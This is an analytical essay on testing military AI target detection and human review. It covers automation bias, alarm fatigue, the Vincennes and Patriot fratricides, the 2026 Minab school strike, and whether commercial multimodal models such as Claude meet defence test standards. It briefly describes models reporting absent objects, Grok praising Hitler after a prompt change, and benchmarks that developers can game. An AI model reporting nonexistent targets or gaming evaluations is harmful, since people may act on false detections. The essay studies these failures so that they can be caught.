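The armed drone's safety rating depended on how many of its mistakes human reviewers would catch. Testing the detector alone can't measure this, because it varies with the reviewers' workload, training and trust in the software.

In the earlier search for launchers among civilian trucks, a drone that barely met its requirements averaged 15 false reports and 1.6 correct ones an hour. Suppose an analyst reviews every report and passes on those that look right. The table compares a careful analyst, who rejects 95% of the false reports and accepts 90% of the correct ones, with a trusting analyst, who rejects 70% and accepts 95%.

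| Passed on per hour | No review | Careful analyst | Trusting analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 15 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Launchers | 1.6 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Share correct | 10% | 66% | 25% |

With the same detector, one team sends its commander six times as many false targets as the other.

A human reviewer works like a second sensor, so review catches fewer false detections when the reviewer and the model tend to make the same mistakes. A truck that the model mistakes for a launcher, such as a long flatbed carrying pipes under a tarpaulin, would often mislead a person too. A reviewer who correctly rejects 95% of all ordinary trucks may therefore reject a much smaller share of those the model has mislabeled. Showing the reviewer the model's label first makes them even more likely to repeat its mistakes.

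### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when available evidence contradicts it. It leads people to act on false reports and to overlook objects the machine didn't report.

Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where specialists also examine images for small, rare objects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

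| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference to their accuracy when the suggestion was right, but more than doubled it when the suggestion was wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists incorrectly graded over half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. These figures compare accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have done without any.

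Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could then change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among people with greater knowledge. The researchers didn't train anyone, so they didn't measure what a course would do, but the result is a reason to check whether a short introduction to a new system makes operators overconfident in it.

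Long use of detection software may also make people worse at searching without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths. When working without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Still, a military trial should include some hours with the detector switched off, ideally with analysts who have already used it for months.

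### Alarm fatigue and the review queue

People respond to alarms more slowly, or stop responding, once they have learned that most are false. In a laboratory experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), volunteers worked on another task while alarms sounded that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most volunteers' response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were genuine. People who respond to a quarter of alarms, and can't tell real ones from false ones, will ignore about three quarters of the real ones.

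People also search less carefully when targets are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If half the images in a trial show a launcher, analysts will therefore appear more vigilant than they will be on a normal shift.

Analysts in the same unit can trust some detections too little and others too much. After a week of false alarms, they might dismiss most reports with a confidence score of 0.6, yet approve those above 0.95 while barely checking them. The highest-scoring reports may then get the least scrutiny, which is dangerous if the model makes high-confidence errors.

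Time pressure rises sharply as the number of reports approaches what an analyst can handle. For example, an analyst who needs exactly two minutes per report can handle 30 an hour. If reports arrive at random, the average wait before review begins is about one minute at 15 reports an hour, nine minutes at 27, and 29 minutes at 29. A launcher can drive away while its report is in the queue. At 40 reports an hour, the analyst has to cut each check to 90 seconds or leave ten unchecked every hour, and a supervisor who sees only an empty queue won't know that the checks have become shorter.

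### Testing the detector and the operator together

The most direct test is to plant false alarms among correct detections and count how many the operators reject. Testers can take the false alarms from earlier flights over ground with no launchers. These are better than artificial ones because they contain whatever caused the model's error.

For each planted report, testers record whether the operator rejected it and how long the decision took. They then repeat the exercise at higher alert rates. The invented results below assume that one report in ten shows a real launcher.

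| Reports per hour | False reports rejected | Launchers accepted | Median time per decision | False reports accepted per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 70 seconds | 0.5 |
| 30 | 88% | 91% | 55 seconds | 3.2 |
| 60 | 61% | 88% | 30 seconds | 21 |

Six times as many reports lead to about 40 times as many accepted mistakes. A trial run only at ten reports an hour would not show this increase.

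The share of launchers accepted has to be part of the result, because an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the false alarms. Signal-detection theory combines the two shares into a measure of how well someone tells real targets from false ones:

d′ = z(share of launchers accepted) − z(share of false reports accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the table, d′ falls from 3.0 to 1.5 as the alert rate rises, which means the operators have become worse at distinguishing launchers from trucks. If they had only become more willing to say yes, both shares would have risen and d′ would have stayed about the same. A reminder to be more sceptical might help in that case, but it wouldn't give a hurried operator more time to look.

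Testers can measure how seeing the machine's label first affects operators by hiding it for a random half of the reports until the operator has recorded an opinion. If operators reject 95% of false reports in that half and 70% in the other, seeing the label first lowers the rejection rate by about 25 percentage points. Recording an opinion first takes longer, so a unit might require it only for reports that could lead to a strike.

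Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If operators reject 54 of 60 planted alarms, or 90%, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the range is wider if the operators differ a lot in skill. Planting more alarms would narrow the range, but too many would change how the operators behave. Airport security services partly solve this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags during normal work and collecting results over months. A targeting system could do the same only if the software reliably withdrew each planted report before anyone could act on it.

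CSIS describes checking the labels that Maven's AI produces as quick and straightforward, but there is less public information about how well analysts do it. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published the share of false labels that they reject.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with fighter jets. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military inquiry. His team could compare the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the combat system that combined the ship's radar tracks with replies from aircraft transponders.

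The radar data correctly showed an aircraft climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet when the captain fired, and the airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code. Crew members nevertheless reported that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might.

The misidentification began with a matching error. An operator reported a military transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the recordings contain no such code from the airliner. Fogarty's team thought the operator had probably left the equipment set to the airport's distance, so that it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. The crew therefore attached a real signal to the wrong track, much as fusion software can attach a command vehicle's radio to a farmer's truck. The crew also checked an airline timetable but failed to match it to the flight, which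 had left 27 minutes late.

The captain of the USS Vincennes had less than four minutes, during a gun battle, to decide whether to fire on what turned out to be an Iranian airliner. Waiting was also risky, because an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on the frigate Stark in the same region a year earlier. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident. Some later researchers put more weight on the system's track numbers. Aegis had given the airliner a new number and reassigned the old one to a distant US aircraft that was descending, so anyone who entered the old number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

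The crew believed each other's spoken reports over correct data in their own system, which is nearly the reverse of automation bias. But the system's design made the data hard to use. Altitude appeared as a number on small screens, so an operator had to remember earlier numbers to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. In his comments on the inquiry, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended improving the displays.

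A test of the Vincennes's radar or tracking software would have found nothing wrong. A better test would put a full crew in a simulated surface battle, send an airliner towards them and have one operator announce a false identification. Testers would then compare every altitude the crew called out with the recorded altitude. In response to the case, the Navy set up a research programme that studied decision-making under stress in simulated Aegis scenarios.

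### Patriot batteries and two friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Both times the system reported an incoming missile.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border hit a British Tornado returning to base. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the radar tracked a real object, but the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado could meet them. The aircraft's transponder didn't answer the battery's identification request, probably because of a fault. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it lacked the wider air picture that might have revealed the mistake.

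The crew had about one minute to decide. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The board found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats, with too little on false alarms and the threats specific to Iraq. The crew made the final decision, but little in their equipment or preparation would have helped them decide differently.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). A commander ordered the launchers readied, apparently expecting to decide separately whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The incident involved both a sensing or fusion error, which produced the false track, and a human misunderstanding of the operating mode.

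In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, which created millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. Iraq fired few missiles in comparison. If there were two million such opportunities, a system that made a fatal mistake in one per million would be expected to shoot down two friendly aircraft.

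Testers could have found the Tornado error beforehand by running the classification software on recordings of friendly jets returning to base, with the transponder replies removed, and counting how many jets it labelled as missiles. Testing for the F/A-18 error requires several batteries operating close together, because interference between radars is one suspected source of the false track. It also requires giving crews planted missile tracks in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board noted that the friend-or-foe equipment had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and its members were puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

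### The school at Minab

Airwars (2026) counts 123 children among those killed at the Shajarah Tayyebeh school on 28 February 2026. As of June, the United States had officially acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment put the United States at fault. President Trump, however, has said "I don't think it was us" (Sky News, *Senators demand Pentagon reveals outcome of Minab school strike probe*, 2026).

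The Pentagon does not appear to have made its full findings public. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, ordered an administrative investigation, which usually includes interviews or sworn statements and can lead to disciplinary action, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The investigator submitted a version in April. By October the report was nearly finished, but advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The public account therefore rests mainly on anonymous sources, including the press reports that 25 senators cited in a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

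Nothing in that account points to a faulty sensor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images showed the school got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software caused the mistake. No evidence made public so far shows that a detector picked out the building or mislabeled it.

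The errors that sources describe are in the data and in decisions about it. The Defense Intelligence Agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, which may help explain why the entry for a supposed naval site was so old. The main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Its automated replacement is years late. Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing problems in 2020, years before people died. A weakness in Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment had also been reported years before the deaths in that case.

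Several checks could have caught the outdated entry:

| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| An analyst's review in 2019 | The analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Later reviews of the site | Nobody updated the database |
| Warnings about old intelligence | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Optional vetting of the intelligence behind a target | Unclear whether anyone requested it |
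| Final review, 24 to 48 hours before a strike | Unclear whether reviewers asked for a computer comparison of old and new images |

The bypassed warnings are the closest parallel to an operator dismissing an alarm. They were part of the platform that planners use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Commanders ignored them for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, sources told CNN's Cohen in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. The number of targets that carried such warnings isn't public. If most did, the warnings would have been little help to commanders in deciding which sites to recheck first, and alarm fatigue may have contributed to their being ignored.

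Cooper told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active missile base. A US official told Cohen that it was also delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's sources objected that the military had never ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid new mistakes. The official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the intelligence review.

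A UN fact-finding mission reached a much harsher conclusion in September, finding "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators considered US forces reckless. The mission described the attack as indiscriminate and rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. That finding is compatible with an outdated target list, because a missile can accurately hit a building that should not have been on the list.

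Some critics blame AI more broadly for speeding up targeting. Defense One (2026) argued that Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate them. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. This argument could hold even if no AI found the school, because software that lets planners process more targets per hour can leave less time for each one, including targets from old lists. But there are no public figures on how long reviewers spent on this target, and the senators noted that the administration had weeks to plan. Staffing is another possible cause, since Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one the month before the March report in Air Force Times.

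Semafor argues nearly the opposite, that AI could have prevented the strike, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. That is plausible for this building, but automatic checks across thousands of sites would also produce false warnings, and someone would have to find time to review them.

Simply entering a correction in the analysts' tool and checking whether it reached the target database would have exposed part of the fault. Auditors could also compare a random sample of entries with recent images. If 5% of the entries were seriously out of date, a sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

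Because warnings were bypassed, testers should run a rehearsal with real commanders and a realistic deadline. They would add sites they know have changed use, attach the normal warnings and count how many of those sites the commanders approve as targets. They could then repeat the exercise with software that blocks an old target until someone checks a new image, and compare how many wrong targets each version stops and how many hours it adds.

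## Whether commercial multimodal models can meet the test standards

Software could use a commercial multimodal model to check an old target against a new image. Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all accept images as well as text, and one of them might have identified the play area in a recent satellite image of the school at Minab. They are foundation models, which companies train on very large, varied datasets and sell for many purposes. The Pentagon already uses such models alongside its specialised detectors, but its test procedures were written for detectors.

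### What commercial models do with detections

| Job | Example | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Turns 300 detections into a paragraph for a commander | Changes a number or leaves out the uncertainty |
| Querying | Answers "Which launchers appeared near the river this week?" | Searches the wrong dates and misses some |
| Ranking | Orders 300 possible targets by importance | Puts a doubtful detection at the top |
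| Interpreting imagery | Looks for launchers in the image itself | Reports an absent launcher or misses a real one |

When a commercial model only summarises, queries or ranks detections, specialised models still find the objects, so their false-alarm rate stays the same. But the commercial model can change how many false detections people act on. If a detector gives an object a 0.6 score for "launcher" and the commercial model's summary lists it as "a launcher", the commander doesn't learn that the detection was uncertain.

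These errors are fairly easy to test for because the right answer is in the data. Testers can compare every statement in a summary with the list of detections behind it. They can also shuffle the list and ask for the ranking again, since the order in which detections arrive shouldn't affect their importance.

According to CSIS, Maven Smart System uses language models mainly to answer questions in ordinary language and to find patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, Maven took in detections from an outside AI system so that users could ask questions about them. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) covers the same kind of use.

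### Claude's role in the 2026 Iran campaign

Anthropic's Claude was the language model in Maven when the United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have before it existed.

Accounts differ on how much of this work Claude did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, "target identification" and simulated battles. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), Claude coordinated other parts of the system and made them easier to use, but did not detect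 objects or directly recommend targets. The article calls its own description of Maven somewhat speculative.

The accounts may be compatible, since a language model can help planners choose among objects that other software has found, and a reporter could reasonably call that target identification. None of the accounts describes Claude searching raw images for vehicles, so a false detection in the campaign would more likely have begun in a specialised model or an old database. Claude could then have repeated it, ranked it too high or dropped a caveat, but there appear to be no public figures on how often any of that happened.

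The public figures concern speed. An anonymous NGA official told Katrina Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. According to RTÉ, Admiral Cooper said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

The Pentagon has since replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that Maven had moved to other models months earlier. He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. By October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Michael's comparison doesn't show whether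 the new models make fewer mistakes. Whatever planners learned about Claude's mistakes in Iran may not apply to its replacements.

### How an image becomes an answer

A vision-language model accepts an image and a question and produces text. The usual design works as follows:

1. Software resizes the image if necessary and cuts it into small square patches.
2. A network called a vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers, known as image tokens.
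3. A further layer converts these into the format that the language model uses for pieces of text.
4. The language model calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the answer and repeats.

Claude uses patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*. The truck beside the treeline covered 14 by 5 pixels, so it would fill about 9% of one patch. The token for that patch would mostly represent grass and trees.

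The full radar image is 20,000 pixels on a side, far too large for a single request. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gives example image sizes of up to 1,092 by 1,092 pixels. If software shrank the whole radar image to that size, each pixel would cover about nine metres of ground, and the truck would be smaller than a pixel. A user who uploads the image and asks for launchers may get a fluent answer even though no launcher could be visible in the shrunken version.

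The alternative is to cut the image into 361 tiles and ask the model about each one. That takes about 570,000 tokens, which would cost about $6 at the $10 per million that Anthropic charges for the newer Claude Fable 5, if the same formula applies. False alarms are a bigger obstacle than cost, because every tile is another chance for one. The drone's requirement allowed 0.05 false alarms per square kilometre, or five in this 100-square-kilometre image. To meet it, the model could falsely report a launcher in at most 1.4% of the tiles.

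### Why a model can report an absent object

The language model learned from its training data which words tend to go together. These associations help when the image is clear, but when it is unclear, they can lead the model to misidentify an object as something that would fit the scene.

Suppose a blurred shape in an earth shelter fits a launcher and a farm trailer equally well. If 60% of similar training images had captions that mentioned launchers, the model may give "launcher" a probability of about 60%. But if only one in 1,000 such shelters in the search area holds a launcher, "launcher" will almost always be the wrong answer. A specialised detector can have the same problem, but its developers choose the mixture of training images and can correct for it. The buyer of a commercial model usually doesn't know the mixture.

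The wording of the question matters too, because "How many launchers are in this image?" suggests that there is at least one. Once the model has written "two launchers", it generates the rest of the answer partly from those words. It may then describe the launchers' colour and position, which makes the report more convincing without adding any evidence.

*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows four kinds of error in models' answers about overhead images. In one, a model described a nonexistent swing with a triangular roof and a hanging seat. In the others, a model failed to report vehicles entering a car park, gave the wrong colour for a basketball court, and misplaced a vehicle relative to its surroundings. For a military user, the swing would be a false alarm and the unreported vehicles would be misses. The errors occurred in the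 models' written reasoning, so they could go undetected in a test that marks only the final answer.

### Why there is no adjustable threshold by default

A vision-language model normally returns only words, such as "Yes, there is a launcher," without the score a detector provides. Testers therefore can't set a threshold, so they get only one point on the trade-off curve between missed and false detections, with no direct way to move along it.

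There are several ways to create a score, all imperfect. The best is to set a threshold on the ratio of the probabilities the model calculates for "yes" and "no", as with a likelihood ratio. Only some commercial interfaces give users these probabilities. The probabilities are also less useful if the model writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning may already have settled the answer.

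Another way is to ask the same question 20 times with random variation switched on and count the yeses. This costs 20 times as much and gives only 21 possible scores. It also can't separate very strong evidence from strong evidence, which strict false-alarm limits require. A model with a 99.9% probability of answering "yes" will do so all 20 times in 98% of cases, so its score will usually be the same as that of a model with a higher probability.

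Users can also ask the model for a confidence score between 0 and 100. Suppose it never gives a score above 95 and gives 95 to 3% of empty tiles. No threshold could then bring the false-alarm rate below 3% without rejecting every report, but the drone's requirement allows only 1.4%. Telling the model to "report only launchers you are certain about" may reduce false alarms, but nobody can predict by how much, so testers would have to treat every change of wording as a new setting and measure it.

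Training a model to be a more helpful assistant can also worsen its calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report gives an expected calibration error on multiple-choice exam questions of 0.007 before this training and 0.074 after it. The result is old and covers only text, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model's probabilities are calibrated on radar images.

### What tests of these models have found

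Early results were poor. In 2023 Li and colleagues asked vision-language models whether particular objects were in photographs. Half of the objects were absent, but several models answered "yes" almost every time. On *GEOBench-VLM*, a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions about satellite and aerial images, the best model was right 41.7% of the time, about twice the rate for guessing. Kane and Chaudhry cite another older benchmark, HalluLens, on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. HalluLens tests only text, so it can't measure how often a model reports a vehicle that isn't there. Current models are much better, so none of these figures should be used as evidence about them.

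*Claude Fable 5 for Vision*, from the computer-vision software vendor Roboflow, reports uneven abilities in a more recent general test, with results from June 2026.

| Task | Claude Fable 5 passed |
|---|---|
| Understanding objects | 14 of 14 |
| Spatial understanding | 15 of 19 |
| Finding defects | 11 of 15 |
| Reading documents | 7 of 9 |
| Counting objects | 3 of 10 |

The model passed 50 of 67 tasks (74.6%), which put it tenth on the leaderboard. Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 56 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 49. With so few tasks, a one-task difference is not meaningful, and even the counting score is compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. The low counting score is still plausible because, according to Stream, Anthropic's documentation describes Claude's counts as approximate. Counting is also almost automatic with a specialised detector, since software only has to count the boxes.

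According to the documentation, the model also gives inexact coordinates and can make mistakes on very small or rotated images. These limitations matter for overhead imagery, where vehicles are small and point in every direction. Under the drone's requirement, a report is correct only if it lies within ten metres of a launcher. At half a metre per pixel, that is 20 pixels, less than the width of one patch.

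Roboflow's test is not a test of military imagery. Researchers have built several benchmarks that come closer:

| Benchmark | Imagery | Relevance to false detections |
|---|---|---|
| *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0* (2026) | Synthetic-aperture radar | Compares foundation models on radar interpretation |
| *RRS-10K* (2026) | Rare satellite and aerial scenes | Covers subjects that training data may lack |
| *RSHallu* (2026) | Satellite and aerial | Measures invented content |
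| *ThermEval* (2026) | Thermal | Tests whether models can estimate temperature |
| *IF-Bench* (2025) | Infrared | Tests understanding of scenes, positions and heat |

*IF-Bench* concludes that multimodal models are still limited on infrared images. One likely reason is that most of their training images are ordinary photographs, in which a bright area is usually well lit or pale. In a thermal image, brightness usually represents heat, but some cameras show hot objects as dark. *ThermEval* therefore includes questions that require numerical temperature estimates, whereas an earlier benchmark used only yes-or-no questions. Testers could also invert the brightness scale and state the change in the prompt. A model that uses the temperatures should give the same answer.

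Typical questions in *IF-Bench* ask which area looks hottest or how two cars are positioned. They test whether a model can interpret an image, but do not measure how often it reports a vehicle in an empty field. To measure that, testers need to ask the same simple question about many empty images. If the model raised no false alarms on about 220 separate empty tiles, they could conclude with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below the drone's limit of 1.4% per tile. That is a small test for this field, and any laboratory with suitable images could run it.

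Specialised networks scored highly on familiar radar images but did so badly in new scenes that a commercial model might compete there even with mediocre results. The scores are rarely comparable, though, because specialised networks draw boxes at a chosen threshold while commercial models answer questions. A fair comparison would use the same unseen images and adjust both systems to the same number of false alarms per square kilometre.

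Developers can also adapt a vision-language model to radar. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) reports a feasibility study of fine-tuning one on MSTAR to name vehicles, write captions and answer questions. Testers should also run such a model on MSTAR images with the vehicle removed. If it can still name the vehicle, it is probably recognising the background, as the older networks did.

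Contradictory inputs have received too little attention. In 2021 researchers at OpenAI attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and the vision model CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A military user might create a similar conflict by giving a model a picture of an empty field and a detector's report of a launcher. Suppose the model reports a launcher in 4% of empty fields without the detector's text and in 70% with it. The model would then mostly be copying the text, so its agreement would be nearly useless as a check on the detector.

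### The Air Force's planning trials

The Air Force has tested AI on a later stage of targeting, matching aircraft and weapons to targets. Six industry teams and one Air Force team built software for this task at the second Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), held near Las Vegas in summer 2025. Crews using the software then competed against crews without it.

The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that not all the software's options were workable. For example, it could propose an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would block the weapon's sensor. He said people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future, and that the two-week trial had left too little time to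 build in safeguards.

If checking each option takes two minutes, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the crews needed to write three of their own. The software saves time only if checking is quick or if crews can reject bad options automatically. For example, a simple rule could have excluded options that used infrared weapons in cloud.

These results measure planning. The trial gave every team an identified target, so it didn't test whether the software would detect a real target or report a false one. A system that plans well could still choose a weapon for a launcher that isn't there. The published results also don't show how much of the software used commercial language models.

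### What the testing manual leaves out

Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 does not apply to generative AI, which includes commercial multimodal models. It states that it will be updated once test procedures for generative AI mature. Despite this exclusion, the manual defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, and lists it among the things that can push a system outside its expected limits.

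The exclusion doesn't ban generative models, and the general rules on operational testing still apply to them. A programme can also follow the manual voluntarily. But these models have the fewest specific rules despite being the hardest to test, because the manual doesn't require a programme to test them on hidden data, obtain their training data or watch for drift.

The gap is a problem for a mixed system such as Maven. The manual's procedures suit the detector that produces 17 reports of possible launchers, two of them real, but don't cover the language model that summarises the reports as "17 launchers". The commander could receive 15 false targets even if each part had passed whatever test applied to it.

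In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, asked companies for an evaluation harness that could test models of any kind. An evaluation harness is software that gives different models the same tasks and scores their answers. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) describes the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT. Companies had less than two weeks to respond, with a deadline of 24 March.

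The government wanted the harness to work on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, test new models automatically, simulate poor communications and run attacks against the models. It also asked for benchmarks that developers can't easily game. According to Military Times (2026), the tests must show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. For false detections, testers could give the same images to analysts alone, to a model alone, and to analysts who use the model.

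Such a system would make tests much easier to repeat, but the features DefenseScoop lists do not include a maximum error rate. An organisation could run every new model through the harness and still have no agreed score at which to reject it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the Pentagon lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, particularly for open-ended uses.

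### Seven requirements, one by one

The manual's requirements and the usual practices for detectors still offer a reasonable standard for a commercial model that helps to find targets.

| Requirement | As usually sold | With contract terms or added components |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | No | Yes, with a frozen copy |
| Access to training data | No | Only for data added for military use |
| Independent test set | Yes, if testers collect new images | Better, if the supplier never sees them |
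| Repeatable answers | Not reliably | Largely |
| Calibrated confidence | No | Yes, for a narrow task |
| Bounded use | No | Yes, with software that restricts inputs and answers |
| Retesting after updates | Not guaranteed | Yes, with notice and time to test |

A detector stored on a drone changes only when someone replaces it, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can change the model, its safety filters or its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every question. A new prompt or filter can greatly change the model's behaviour even if its learned values stay the same. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute points to an incident in which xAI's Grok praised Hitler after the company updated its system prompt.

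A contract can solve this by giving the government a frozen copy on its own network and a record of the prompt, the settings and how software prepares each image. This is simpler when developers publish a model's learned values, because anyone can keep the file. But computing power is a constraint. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department can't use commercial data centres to train models on classified data and wants money for government-owned ones, Harper reported. Freezing a model also means giving up some of the rapid improvement that makes commercial models attractive.

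Commercial models are least likely to meet the requirement for access to training data. The manual says testers should have access to this data, and that contracts should seek access to the model's learned values and training methods. Most suppliers treat all of this as secret. Even with full access, testers couldn't inspect such a huge collection the way they might inspect 50,000 images of launchers. According to Defense One, the Pentagon plans to license commercial models and customise them with its own data. Testers could inspect that data to see which launchers it included, but not to find out what the model had learned about launchers before customisation.

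Testers need access to a model's training data partly to check that it doesn't contain their test images. With commercial models, they can avoid most of this problem by collecting new images after training has ended. Public sets such as MSTAR, which has been available since the 1990s, are unsafe because they may be in any large model's training data. If testers send the new images to the supplier's servers, the supplier could in principle use them to improve the next version, so the test should run on a closed network or under a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping them.

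Repeatability depends partly on settings. Users can often set a model to choose the most probable piece of text every time. Small differences can remain between runs, because busy servers may group calculations differently, which changes how the results are rounded. If "truck" and "launcher" are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which word the model chooses and everything after it. Dedicated hardware with fixed settings removes most of this variation.

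Testers can measure the remaining variation by running 400 images five times each and counting how many get different answers across runs. If 16 do, the answers for 4% of the images depend partly on chance. Perfect repeatability can be a problem, however, if the model makes the same false detection every time.

To get calibrated confidence, the programme could use military images with known answers to train a small model that adjusts the commercial model's probabilities to match its measured accuracy. This is feasible for a question such as "launcher or not?" in one type of terrain, but not for every question an analyst might type, because each kind of question needs its own data. Any new version of the commercial model would also need a new correction.

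Bounded use conflicts most directly with how companies sell these models. A detector with ten classes can produce only ten labels, while a vision-language model will respond to almost any question about almost any image. Prompt instructions are a weak limit because the model may not follow them. Separate software can limit the model more reliably by accepting only images from approved sensors and viewing angles, asking a fixed question, and discarding any answer that isn't on a list. An approval could then cover that narrow tool, and users could still ask other questions if the screen marked those answers as untested.

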